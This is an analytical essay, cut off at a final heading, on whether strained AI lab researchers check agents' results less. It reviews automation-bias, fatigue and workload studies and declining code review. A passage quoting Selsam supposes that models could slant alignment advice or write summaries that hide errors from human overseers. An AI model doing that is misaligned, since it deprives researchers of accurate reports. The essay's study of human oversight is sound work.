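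The researcher has some advantages over the students who did the life-support task. She doesn't have to enter a carbon dioxide reading every minute, and she can usually put a result aside until she has time to think about it, at least when no deadline is close. She knows much more about her field than a student knows about life support after a few hours of training, and she probably cares whether the result is true.

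She also sees agents fail often. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, whereas the aid in the life-support experiment had been right 18 times in a row. People who watched the less steady system in the 1993 experiment caught more of its failures, so frequent failures might keep researchers alert. But most of the failures researchers see are obvious, such as a program that won't run, and they can notice those without reading a plausible result sceptically. Agents that fail less often would also give them fewer reminders to check. If obvious failures decline faster than hidden ones, researchers could become worse at catching errors even as the agents improve.

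The experiments make it likely that researchers will sometimes accept a wrong result they could have caught, particularly when supervising several agents at once. They give little indication of how often this would happen, because the share of people who followed wrong advice ranged from about 5% of the students who had already seen their aid fail to virtually all of the pilots, and none of these people were reviewing research.

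## Does being tired or overloaded make people check less?

Whether people check less when they are tired or busy seems to depend on the kind of strain. Having too many tasks or too little time often reduces checking, with some exceptions, but losing a night's sleep increased it in the most relevant experiment. Showing that strain reduces checking requires a comparison with people who are not tired or busy, because most participants in experiments on automation bias were rested and many of them still accepted wrong advice.

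### Competing tasks

The 1993 experiment, in which people caught nearly all the automation's failures when they had nothing else to do, is still some of the clearest evidence that busy people check less. In *Performance, Workload, And Fatigue Changes Associated with Automation*, Harris, Hancock and colleagues (1995) also tested the effect of removing a task. Participants had to steer, manage resources and monitor several displays. When a computer took over the steering, they monitored the displays more slowly but more accurately, and they reported a lower workload. Their fatigue rose just as much as when they steered by hand, so the gain in accuracy probably came from having more attention to spare.

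Overloaded people don't always rely on automation. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describes an earlier experiment in which people operated several simulated drones under a heavy mental load. They became less accurate at examining images and left more of them unexamined, but they used the automated aid less. The equivalent at a lab would be leaving an agent's result unread in a queue, which wastes the agent's work but doesn't let an error through. An error can get through if a deadline forces someone to approve the result without reading it.

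### Too little time

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of cancerous cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with access to an AI system's estimates. Half of the images came with a time limit. The researchers measured an automation bias rate of about 7%, counting cases in which an expert replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing the AI's.

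The time limit did not make this more common. But when it happened under time pressure, the final estimates were further from the truth, and the experts gave the AI's estimates more weight in general. A standard way to measure this weight is to divide how far a person moves by how far away the advice was. An expert who first says 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of

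(50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5

That weight is often about right for good advice that doesn't depend on one's own estimate, and people typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3. The AI also improved the experts' estimates overall and offset some of the harm done by the time limit. So the hurried experts relied more on advice that usually helped them, but they made bigger errors when it was wrong.

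Time pressure can even help when people would otherwise second-guess a good system. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier research by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow it and did at least as well as the aid. In another experiment, where people searched for targets with a simulated drone, time pressure again made them rely more on the aid, but they performed worse when the aid was unreliable.

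Rosbach and colleagues cite two experiments by Rieger and Manzey (2020) as showing the opposite, that people relied on automation less when time was critical. Participants screened X-rays of luggage, in one condition with only 4.5 seconds for each image. Perhaps people in a great hurry don't stop to consult the aid. The effect of time pressure may also depend on when people see the advice. According to *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people under time pressure were quicker and followed wrong AI advice more often when the advice came first than in the other arrangements tested. People without time pressure showed no such pattern. On Friday afternoon, the researcher probably also sees the AI's conclusion first, in the agent's summary with its two-point gain.

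Two recent studies come closer to her work. In *PaperTrail* (2026), people used an AI system to answer questions about scholarly papers, and more than half said lack of time made it harder to engage properly with the evidence. One said they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint" and spent less time checking. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) looked at hackathons, where teams build software against a short deadline. Participants who preferred to review AI-written work in small pieces accepted larger contributions under pressure and checked them less. Some also lacked the knowledge to judge the output, which more time alone might not have fixed.

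A hackathon is quite like the week before a model release, since people have the same few hours for building and checking, and others see only what they build. But the evidence here is participants' own accounts of what they did, and nobody tested whether giving some of them more time led them to catch more errors.

### How often people blame lack of time

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks and said they thought critically in 59% of them, which could mean checking a source, testing code or working out what to ask for. When they explained in their own words what got in the way, lack of time was far from the most common answer.

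| What got in the way of critical thinking | Participants (of 319) |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI or reliance on it | 83 |
| Difficulty revising the request or improving the answer | 72 |
| Difficulty judging the answer, for example in an unfamiliar subject | 58 |
| The task seemed trivial | 55 |
| Lack of time | 44 |
| It was not part of their job | 11 |

One of the 44 was a sales worker who had to meet a daily quota or risk dismissal and didn't "have much room to ponder over the result". One of the 11 wrote marketing copy with ChatGPT and left the verification to colleagues. A lab could have the same problem without anyone being overworked if each person assumes that someone later in the process will check.

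Confidence in the AI also predicted less critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, went with about half the odds that a person reported thinking critically about the task (log-odds coefficient −0.69; e^−0.69 ≈ 0.5). People who were more confident that they could do the task themselves reported more critical thinking.

The survey probably understates the role of time. Lee and colleagues didn't ask every participant whether they had been in a hurry, and someone who is rushed and also trusts the AI might mention only the trust. They didn't measure workload or tiredness either. Still, if lack of time were the main reason people don't check, more than 14% of them would probably have mentioned it.

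### A night without sleep

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin tested the effects of sleep loss in an experiment published in 2011. Thirty-two engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system from the group's other experiments, once during the day and once at night, a week apart. They started the night session at 4 a.m., after 20 hours awake. On a seven-point sleepiness scale, they averaged 2.4 during the day and 4.7 at night.

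Each session had five 40-minute blocks. The students worked without help in the first and last blocks and had an automated aid in the middle three. The aid diagnosed faults, and for half the students it also carried out the repair once they had approved it. The experimenters had warned everyone to check its diagnoses. They recorded how long each student took to order a repair after the alarm, and what share of the necessary readings the student opened before doing so. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis at the end of the fourth block of the second session. Half the students encountered this failure by day and half at night.

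The tired students checked more. They took 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair, compared with 19.6 during the day, and opened 97% of the necessary readings, up from 92%. Seven of the 16 students who met the wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who met it at night. The groups were small, but if sleep loss made no difference, a difference at least this large would occur only about 4% of the time. The daytime students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of about 62% of the readings they needed, while those who caught it had opened all of them.

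The students took more care at night, but they also rated the work as harder and were slower at one of their two side tasks, clicking the icon. Those with the more automated aid also had more trouble at night when it was taken away and they had to manage faults by hand. The usual explanation is that tired people keep up their performance on what they see as their main task and do worse on the rest.

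The experimenters had thought tired people might save effort by trusting the aid. They suggested instead that the students knew they were impaired and took more care to avoid mistakes, which would fit other findings that people take fewer risks after losing sleep. Checking may also have helped the students stay awake. If so, the effect might be limited to fairly undemanding work.

In the Friday calculation, fatigue lowered the chance of catching an error from 0.7 to 0.4, but a tired researcher can work more slowly. If an extra half-hour brings the chance back up to 0.7, the check takes 2.5 hours and saves 2.8 on average, so she should still do it in a quiet week. In the crowded week, when each hour is worth 1.5, the time spent checking is worth 3.75, which is more than the check saves, so she should not. Sleep loss and a heavy workload could therefore do much more harm together than sleep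 loss does alone.

### Tired at five in the morning

*Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, a NASA-funded study by Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, repeated part of the Berlin result without keeping anyone awake. In it, 49 people used the same life-support simulation at either five in the morning, when the body clock is near its lowest point, or five in the afternoon. Before the aid's first wrong diagnosis, the morning group inspected the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the afternoon group. The morning group also took more steps to confirm the wrong diagnosis than they had taken with a correct one, while the afternoon group did not.

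But the extra effort didn't help them find the right answer. Across both groups, only 17% of the repairs people ordered at that point were correct, compared with 89% when the aid had been right, and the time of day made no significant difference.

The same people did a second exercise in which they steered, managed fuel, answered radio messages and watched for warning lights. They noticed a red light 85% of the time in the afternoon but 64% in the early morning, and the gap appeared only when the steering was difficult. They had rated watching the lights as boring and unimportant. Clegg and colleagues link this to their earlier review of sleep research, in which sleep loss harmed simple tasks, such as keeping watch, more than complex ones.

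So it may matter a great deal whether researchers see reviewing agents' work as their main task. If our researcher thinks her real job is designing the next experiment, she would put the effort that maintained checking in Berlin into the experiment instead, and would review the agents' work less carefully.

### Why the extra care may not last

Lab researchers may not compensate as the students did. The students lost only one night's sleep and knew when the session would end. Extra care takes effort, and someone who has worked too much for six months may have little energy left for it. She may also have stopped noticing that she is tired, and so have no reason to slow down. Research on military pilots lists unconsciously accepting lower standards among the effects of sleep loss.

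The students also knew that experimenters were recording their work. No one is watching when a researcher reviews an agent's code alone late at night, and a colleague who later sees her approval can't tell how carefully she read the code.

The alarm in both life-support experiments probably helped too. Clegg and colleagues included it so that tired people wouldn't fail just because they hadn't noticed the fault. No alarm sounds when test questions have leaked, so looking for them is closer to noticing the red light, the one task that got clearly worse at five in the morning.

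### Hours of continuous work

Long tasks can tire people who have slept well. In Wohleber's main experiment, 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours. In the harder of two image tasks, an aid marked tanks as enemies and the students approved or rejected its recommendation to fire. The aid was right about 87% of the time for half the students and 60% for the others.

On the harder task, students agreed with the aid less and less over time, especially when it was unreliable, although one theory predicted that tired students would save effort by agreeing with it more often. Given its accuracy, they followed it too much at first and too little by the end. After about 45 minutes they also began to let more images expire without examining them. Wohleber suggests that judging the aid's advice had become an extra chore, which students avoided by ignoring the aid.

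People can disagree with an aid without checking it, and the students became less accurate on the harder task during the second hour, particularly with the unreliable aid. Their accuracy recovered in the last 15 minutes, when they knew they were almost finished, so at least some of the decline came from lost motivation rather than lost ability. People who care about their work may therefore decline less, but those on a project with no end in sight may not get the same recovery.

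Fatigue may have a clearer effect on whether people delegate in the first place. In *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving*, participants did a monotonous 35-minute drive, and some could turn on automation whenever they liked. Those who were already tired at the start were more likely to use it, and having it available didn't relieve their fatigue. This is some of the most direct evidence for the second step of the claim, that strain makes people keener to hand work over, although driving in a simulator is very different from doing research.

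### The dispute over decision fatigue

Many people believe in decision fatigue, the idea that making decisions wears out the mind and makes later ones worse. If they are right, people should approve work more carelessly at the end of a long day of reviewing. Much of the idea's appeal came from ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited store that runs down with use.

Large replications have found little support for ego depletion. In *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people and found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The data were four times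 as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was the size the researchers had expected.

A third project, *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), did find a significant effect among 1,775 people, but it was only 0.10 standard deviations. With an effect that small, a randomly chosen "depleted" person would do worse than a randomly chosen comparison person about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In an exploratory analysis of the 36-laboratory project, the effect seemed larger among people who reported more fatigue, so real exhaustion might matter more than a short laboratory task does.

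The best-known real-life example is a study of Israeli parole boards. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso reported that, across 1,112 rulings, the share in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to 65% after a meal break. They cautiously suggested mental depletion as the cause. Critics replied that the order of cases wasn't random, because prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session and had worse chances. Danziger's team answered that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation.

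Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a judge who never tires could produce a similar decline in favourable rulings. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. If a judge avoids starting cases that won't fit before the break, the last cases in a session will mostly be short, and short cases are more often refusals. In his simulation, with five minutes left, 46% of unfavourable cases would still fit but only 12% of favourable ones. This explanation requires the judge to have some idea of how long the next case will take, which Danziger's team doubted. Without that foresight, the simulated drop was much smaller and came only from details of how the analysis handled the data. Tiredness might still explain some of the real decline, but the original figures almost certainly exaggerate its effect.

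Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, ran a better test. They fixed their hypotheses and methods before getting access to records of 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. In the early afternoon, nurses who had worked for about six and a half hours took calls alongside colleagues who had just started, and the system assigned callers to them more or less at random. They also compared calls just before and just after breaks. Tired nurses were no more likely to fall back on their usual rating or to choose a higher one. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it did.

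This is strong evidence against a general decline in judgement over an ordinary working day. It doesn't rule out a decline in accuracy, because nobody knew which ratings were right. It also may not apply to the worst days people describe at AI labs, which are much longer than an ordinary shift.

*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) collects more favourable evidence from 23 studies. One covered 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts, who became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. Analysts who issue many forecasts may be tired, but they also have less time for each. Andersson and colleagues point out that few studies in this field test a prediction made in advance, which makes it easy to find some pattern in the data and call it fatigue.

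### Burnout

No good experiment appears to have tested whether burnout makes people check automated work less. Researchers can keep volunteers awake for a night, but they can't ethically burn them out. A survey could compare burnt-out staff with others, though automation might be a cause of the burnout.

The closest evidence comes from Wohleber's experiment, which concerns a temporary state. Students who felt less energetic and motivated left more images unexamined in the easier task, but they were no more likely to agree with the aid. Someone who is cynical about her job might likewise let reviews pile up. She would also lack the motive that seems to have made the sleepy students careful, because a person who no longer cares whether the result is wrong has no reason to compensate for being tired.

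### A version of the claim that fits the evidence

The third step of the original claim was that people check work less carefully when they delegated it because of overload. None of these experiments varied why people had delegated the work, so that step remains untested. The evidence supports a narrower claim. Whether or not they are tired, people often check less when checking competes with other tasks or a deadline, and the errors they then accept may be larger.

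The claim about fatigue has to be weaker still. A tired person may check as much as usual or more, at least for one night, when checking is clearly her main job and she is prompted to do it. She is more likely to miss things she has to notice unprompted while busy with something else, and errors in an agent's otherwise convincing results are often like this.

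## Does delegating research reduce the workload or add to it?

If people skip checks because other tasks are waiting, delegation might eventually solve the problem, because agents would clear those tasks and researchers would have time to read what the agents produced. In an earlier invented example, an analysis took ten hours by hand but five with an agent, one to specify it and four to check the result. A researcher who does four analyses a month would then spend 20 hours on them instead of 40. But if she starts doing eight a month, she is back to 40 hours, and if she does twelve, she works 20 hours more than she did without agents. Whether delegation brings relief depends on how much new work people take on and how tiring it is to supervise agents.

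### What people do with the time they save

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed staff two days a week, followed the company's internal channels and held more than 40 long interviews with people in engineering, research and other departments. The company paid for AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them. Harvard Business Review published their article in February 2026, and the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted it as *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*.

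Employees worked faster, then took on tasks they would previously have postponed or left to someone else. Product managers and designers began writing code, and engineers had to coach them and finish their work. People also ran several agents at once and constantly switched attention to check on them. Work spread into lunch breaks and evenings because sending a prompt hardly felt like work, and some employees realised later that their breaks no longer refreshed them. As everyone got more done, they came to expect each other to work faster, which made them rely on AI more. One engineer had expected to save time, but found that "you just work the same amount or even more".

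The article covers one company, with no comparison group, and gives no figures for hours worked. The staff might have become busier over those eight months anyway. But an observer in the office can notice things that a survey would miss, such as prompts sent during lunch. The staff also did more without being ordered to. Researchers at a lab probably have even more reason to fill the time they save, because they have rivals to beat and plenty of untested ideas.

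Activity records from many more workers show a similar pattern. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) describes an analysis of 9,140 people at 467 companies between April and September 2026 by ActivTrak, which sells workplace monitoring software. From start to end, the average workday was 7.6 hours for people who didn't use AI and between 8.4 and 9.1 hours for groups of AI users. Heavy users switched between applications about 15% more often than non-users, and their average stretch of uninterrupted work was 37.8 minutes, compared with 48.2 for light users. People with long days may be more likely to adopt AI, so this doesn't show that AI lengthened anyone's day.

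Comparing the same people before and after they adopt AI gives better evidence. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double the number of code changes they completed. The developers reached that target in the tenth month, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. This suggests a team can produce far more without working many more days, although counting days would miss longer hours within each day. Each reviewer also had about twice as many changes to handle.

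### The strain of supervising agents

The phrase "AI brain fry" comes from *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), where it means mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity. In the paper's survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies, 14% of those who used AI at work said they had experienced it. Some described a mental fog, with headaches and slower decisions.

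Supervising AI tools was the most tiring part of using them. People whose tools needed close monitoring reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than people whose tools needed little. Participants reported smaller productivity gains when they used more than three tools at once. Participants with "brain fry" scored 39% higher on a measure of how often they made serious mistakes, and 34% of them intended to quit, compared with 25% of the others.

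People who used AI to cut down on routine tasks had burnout scores 15% lower than people who didn't, but their mental fatigue was no lower. A researcher who hands her debugging to AI agents and spends the day judging their results might therefore become less burnt out but more tired.

These are self-reports from a single survey, and demanding jobs might cause both the heavy supervision and the fatigue. The percentages are also differences in questionnaire scores, so a score 39% higher doesn't mean 39% more mistakes. The question about brain fry named AI as the cause, so the answers can't show whether AI caused it.

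Many programmers say that agents reduce their workload but are demanding to supervise. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 83% said agents reduced their workload and 72% said agents reduced the mental effort their tasks required. Half of all respondents both agreed that agents reduced their workload and rated at least five kinds of supervision as very or extremely demanding.

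The answer may depend on whether researchers ask people about their work in general or about one task at a time. *Beyond Productivity* (2026) reports that people doing everyday software development found tasks more mentally demanding when they used AI, even after accounting for the type of task, how long it took and differences between people. This may be because they saved AI for the harder tasks within each type, but an agent could also do the easy parts of a job and leave a person with one difficult judgement after another. Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, says that he gets a lot done on two or three parallel projects, but that his mental energy for the day is nearly gone after an hour or two.

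### How much more each person produces at the labs

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day (added to the company's shared code) stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much as in 2024, according to Anthropic. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality. But longer programs take reviewers longer to read, even if they do nothing extra.

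In OpenAI's research organisation, agents' total running time overtook human working time in about June 2026. OpenAI reported that the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, and 5.7 by November. In mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000. OpenAI's November update gave a median of $2,400 a day.

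Use of agents is very uneven. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on one day in June. At the 99th percentile, the daily total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents running around the clock.

Neither running time nor spending shows how much a person has to read. An agent might watch a training run for eight hours and report in one line that nothing went wrong. At JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues compared 404 engineers' use of coding agents with the code they produced over five weeks (*The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 2026). In weeks when engineers used twice as much AI as usual, they typically saved only about 10% more changes to the code. Some of the extra use presumably went to planning, analysis and other work that doesn't appear in the code, and some may have been wasted.

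Anthropic's description of its own work is more direct evidence that the queue has grown. The company says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than it can pursue. Staff therefore give up more for each hour they spend checking than they used to, even though agents do most of the coding.

### What an eightfold rise does to review

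Suppose a researcher works 50 hours a week and spends ten of them reviewing ten code changes, an hour each. Agents then raise the number of changes to 80. At the old rate, she would need 80 hours a week to review them. But she no longer has to write code herself, so suppose she can spend 40 hours on review and keep ten for meetings and instructing agents. The attention each change gets, as a share of what it got before, is

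(new review hours ÷ old review hours) ÷ growth in output = (40 ÷ 10) ÷ 8 = 0.5

She still works 50 hours and spends four times as long reviewing, but she now has only half an hour for each change, half as long as before. If she could spare only 20 hours for review, she would have 15 minutes for each. If the work that needs reading had actually grown only fourfold, the increase Anthropic's research staff estimated for their overall output, 40 hours would be enough to review everything at the old rate.

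If automated review is reliable enough to approve half the changes without her, she can go back to spending an hour on each of the other 40. If it only points out errors, she still has to read all 80, but fewer mistakes get through. Anthropic found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers had missed and that later caused failures of claude.ai.

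Suppose one change in ten contains an error, and she catches 80% of errors in an hour but 60% in half an hour. Suppose too that an automated reviewer catches a third of the errors she misses. Over ten weeks, the results would be as follows.

| | Changes | Errors made | She catches | Automated review catches | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 10 | 8 | – | 2 |
| Eight times the output | 800 | 80 | 48 | – | 32 |
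| With automated review | 800 | 80 | 48 | 11 | 21 |
| With a quarter of the error rate | 800 | 20 | 12 | – | 8 |
| With both | 800 | 20 | 12 | 3 | 5 |

With both improvements, each change is much less likely to contain an uncaught error (about 0.7%, down from 2%), but there are more uncaught errors in total. The total would return to two only if the share of changes containing an error fell from 10% to just under 1%. The total matters more if each error does separate damage, for example by spoiling a different experiment. The one-third figure may also be too generous for research, since a bug that brings down a website is quite different from an unfair comparison between two models.

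### When people misjudge how much time they save

People can be badly wrong about whether AI saves them time. In the first half of 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks in their own projects, whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to speed them up, as Fortune reported, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still thought AI had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

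The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and estimated in February 2026 that AI reduced task time by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included no effect (from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones).

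METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many people refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One wrote, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed". METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may explain some of the refusals, but the refusals also show how attached to AI these developers had become. Timing was also a problem, because people working with several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

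METR has since tried other methods, including an analysis of work records from seven of its own technical staff (METR, 2026). The staff appeared to finish tasks they did with Claude Code between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without it. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the real gain, because the staff wouldn't have bothered with some of those tasks without Claude Code.

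The same issue affected METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, 71 of them researchers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of how much it raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For example, a researcher can now build an interactive dashboard for her data in an afternoon, even if the project doesn't need one. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

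Overestimating the gain can overload a researcher even when the gain is real. Suppose she has 40 hours a week for her projects and thinks agents make her three times as fast, when they actually make her twice as fast. If she agrees to do work that would take 120 hours by hand, it will take her 60. The developers in METR's first trial would have been in roughly the same position, because work they expected to finish in 40 hours with AI would have taken about 60.

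An overloaded researcher could easily conclude that she needs more agents, when the real problem is that she promised too much. She wouldn't discover the error in an ordinary week, because she never does the same analysis both with and without an agent. Delegation also makes many tasks feel easier, and she may mistake the saved effort for saved time. That mistake could keep her enthusiastic about delegation while adding to the overload that makes her want it. This is an inference that nobody appears to have tested on lab researchers.

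Managers can also overestimate how much time AI saves. One participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of software professionals, said their bosses now assumed that everything could go much faster, "so they're giving me more work to do in less time". Other participants said AI had never made their job harder.

### Where delegation brings relief

Delegating work to AI does bring some relief. The lower burnout scores among people who used AI for routine tasks suggest that losing drudgery helps, and in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 72% of developers said agents made coding more enjoyable. Ranganathan and Ye found that AI made it easier to begin a task because people no longer faced a blank page. That helps someone who has been putting off an unpleasant job, but it is also why people started working during lunch breaks.

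A researcher could get any of these benefits without having fewer tasks. She might enjoy her work more, dread fewer parts of it and still have no time to check what her agents produce. Her enthusiasm would be reasonable, but it wouldn't be evidence that delegation had made her less busy.

The labs' clearest evidence that delegation reduces work is a drop in requests for help. OpenAI reports that researchers now post fewer questions in one of its main technical support channels, apparently without asking people elsewhere instead. Several teams that hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments have also seen attendance fall in 2026. One team has stopped holding its sessions and now spends the time on other improvements to its systems. Presumably, researchers spend less time waiting for answers, and the people who help them are interrupted less often.

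## Is AI-generated research being checked less?

Code reviewers on open-source AI projects now write less than half as many comments per line as they did in early 2024. Nobody appears to have published a similar measurement for the leading labs, which keep most of their code private. The evidence about them is mainly staff remarks and an account of code review on one Anthropic team, where machines do most of the reading.

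### Review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public code projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared January to March 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces, with October 2025 to June 2026. For each accepted change, they checked whether anyone other than its author had reviewed it within eight weeks, and counted the comments people left on particular lines.

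The study set apart 42 high-volume accounts, each of which had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. It divided everyone else's changes by whether the code carried a visible sign of AI use, such as a note that Claude Code had generated it.

| Accepted changes | Reviewed by a person | Comments per 1,000 reviewed lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, early 2024 | 78% | 4.0 |
| Ordinary accounts, June 2026, no visible AI use | 79% | 1.8 |
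| Ordinary accounts, June 2026, visible AI use | 71% | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts, early 2024 | 49% | 1.8 |
| High-volume accounts, June 2026 | 20% | 0.8 |

The gap between 79% and 71% may not mean much. It disappears when projects are weighted by their number of core contributors, so it probably comes from projects where a few people accept a lot of code.

The fall in human review of high-volume accounts' changes is smaller among projects that were active throughout the study, where people still reviewed 44% of these changes in June 2026. These accounts may not all belong to agents, because Bodkin's team defined them by volume alone. But their share of accepted changes grew from about 5% to 15%, which is the main reason people reviewed about 68% of all accepted changes in June 2026, down from 76% in early 2024.

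Comments per line fell mostly because changes got longer, and partly because reviewers left fewer comments on each one. In early 2024, the average reviewed change from an ordinary account had about 370 lines and 1.4 comments. By June 2026, the average length was about 600 lines for changes with no visible AI use and 770 for those with visible AI use, and both groups averaged about 1.1 comments per change. Reviewers therefore don't seem to have singled out AI-written code for less attention. They may spend about the same amount of time on each change regardless of length, as busy people might, but the study didn't measure how long reviews took or how much other work reviewers had.

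### What comment counts miss

The number of comments on a code change is only a rough guide to how carefully it was reviewed. A reviewer can read every line of a good change and have nothing to say, while another can leave ten comments about spacing and miss a serious bug.

The line totals also include automatically generated files and copied libraries, which few people would read line by line. If agents add more of these files, comments per line will fall even if people read the important parts as carefully as ever. Automated reviewers could also reduce comments per line by finding bugs before a person looks. In *Agentic Code Review*, addyo describes having Claude Code or Codex sort through batches of changes that other people submit to popular open-source projects.

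The timing is also odd. The figure for changes with no visible AI use had fallen from 4.0 to 2.9 by October 2025, and the study has no data for the 18 months in between. That was about half of the figure's total drop, yet only about 3% of the changes submitted that quarter showed signs of AI. Hidden AI use could explain the early drop, since some tools leave no trace, but so could something unrelated to AI.

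There is some evidence that less human review leads to more errors. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and others of three software projects, in which participation in code review predicted the number of defects found after release. The study was done long before automated reviewers could find many bugs, so the link may be weaker now.

### What people at the labs say

Daniel Selsam, who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, wrote in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that his fellow researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to treat work done by models as truly their own. He added that people increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world" and that he barely looks at raw code himself.

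Besides bugs, Selsam fears that models may already be close to slanting their advice about alignment, perhaps because of how they expect a supervisor to react. If that happened, a researcher who learned about her experiments only from a model's summaries would have little chance of noticing. Selsam is arguing that AI is extremely dangerous, so he may have described his colleagues starkly, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how little code he reads himself. He also says that designing and interpreting ambiguous experiments still holds research back. People at OpenAI therefore still make difficult judgements, though some of them are judging results from code they haven't read.

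Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said staff had no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another had produced. Roon said people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

Boris Cherny's guide to adopting AI presents people reading less as a normal part of progress. At its third stage, where he placed Anthropic in July 2026, the safeguards are automatic reviews and limits on what goes into the agents. People manage by exception, which means they look only at what the system flags. This saves a lot of time but depends on the system flagging the right things. If an agent's report omits the leaked test questions and no automatic review looks for them, nobody has a reason to open the file. Even a well-rested person with time to spare would make this kind of omission error.

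Selsam describes growing dependence on models, roon describes a lack of alternatives, and Cherny describes a deliberate way of working. None of them blames tiredness in these remarks. Roon's comment comes closest to the claim about overload, but it could mean either that there is too much output to read or that the output is too hard to follow.

### Has the checking moved to machines?

A defender of these habits could reply that the labs still check their work but no longer need people to do most of the checking. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) makes the fullest case for this. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, and the team now has machines do most of the code reading too.

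Before a colleague sees a change, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent that hasn't followed the work reads the new code. Several agents then look for bugs, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review checks for security flaws. A classifier rates the change's risk and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it, though changes to some parts of the code always need human approval. Anthropic's staff try the new version before customers get it, and the team can quickly undo a change that causes problems.

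The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author of the change. It treats human attention as the scarce resource and tries to use as little of it as possible without causing more failures. This is one of the clearest examples of a shortage of time leading people to check less, but the team chose it openly and built other safeguards, unlike a tired researcher who approves code she meant to read.

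From June to September 2026, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. The total number of undone changes may still have risen. If accepted changes exactly doubled and the share undone fell by exactly 40%, the total would be 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times as high. Better models could also have lowered the share by making fewer mistakes, regardless of how carefully the changes were reviewed.

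The rate of undone work is a better measure for a product than for research. If a change breaks a button, users complain and the team undoes it. But when an agent compares two models unfairly by training one for more steps, the comparison still produces a believable number, so nobody complains. A research group could therefore have a very low rate because its checks are excellent or because it rarely discovers its mistakes.

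### When a machine reviewer helps

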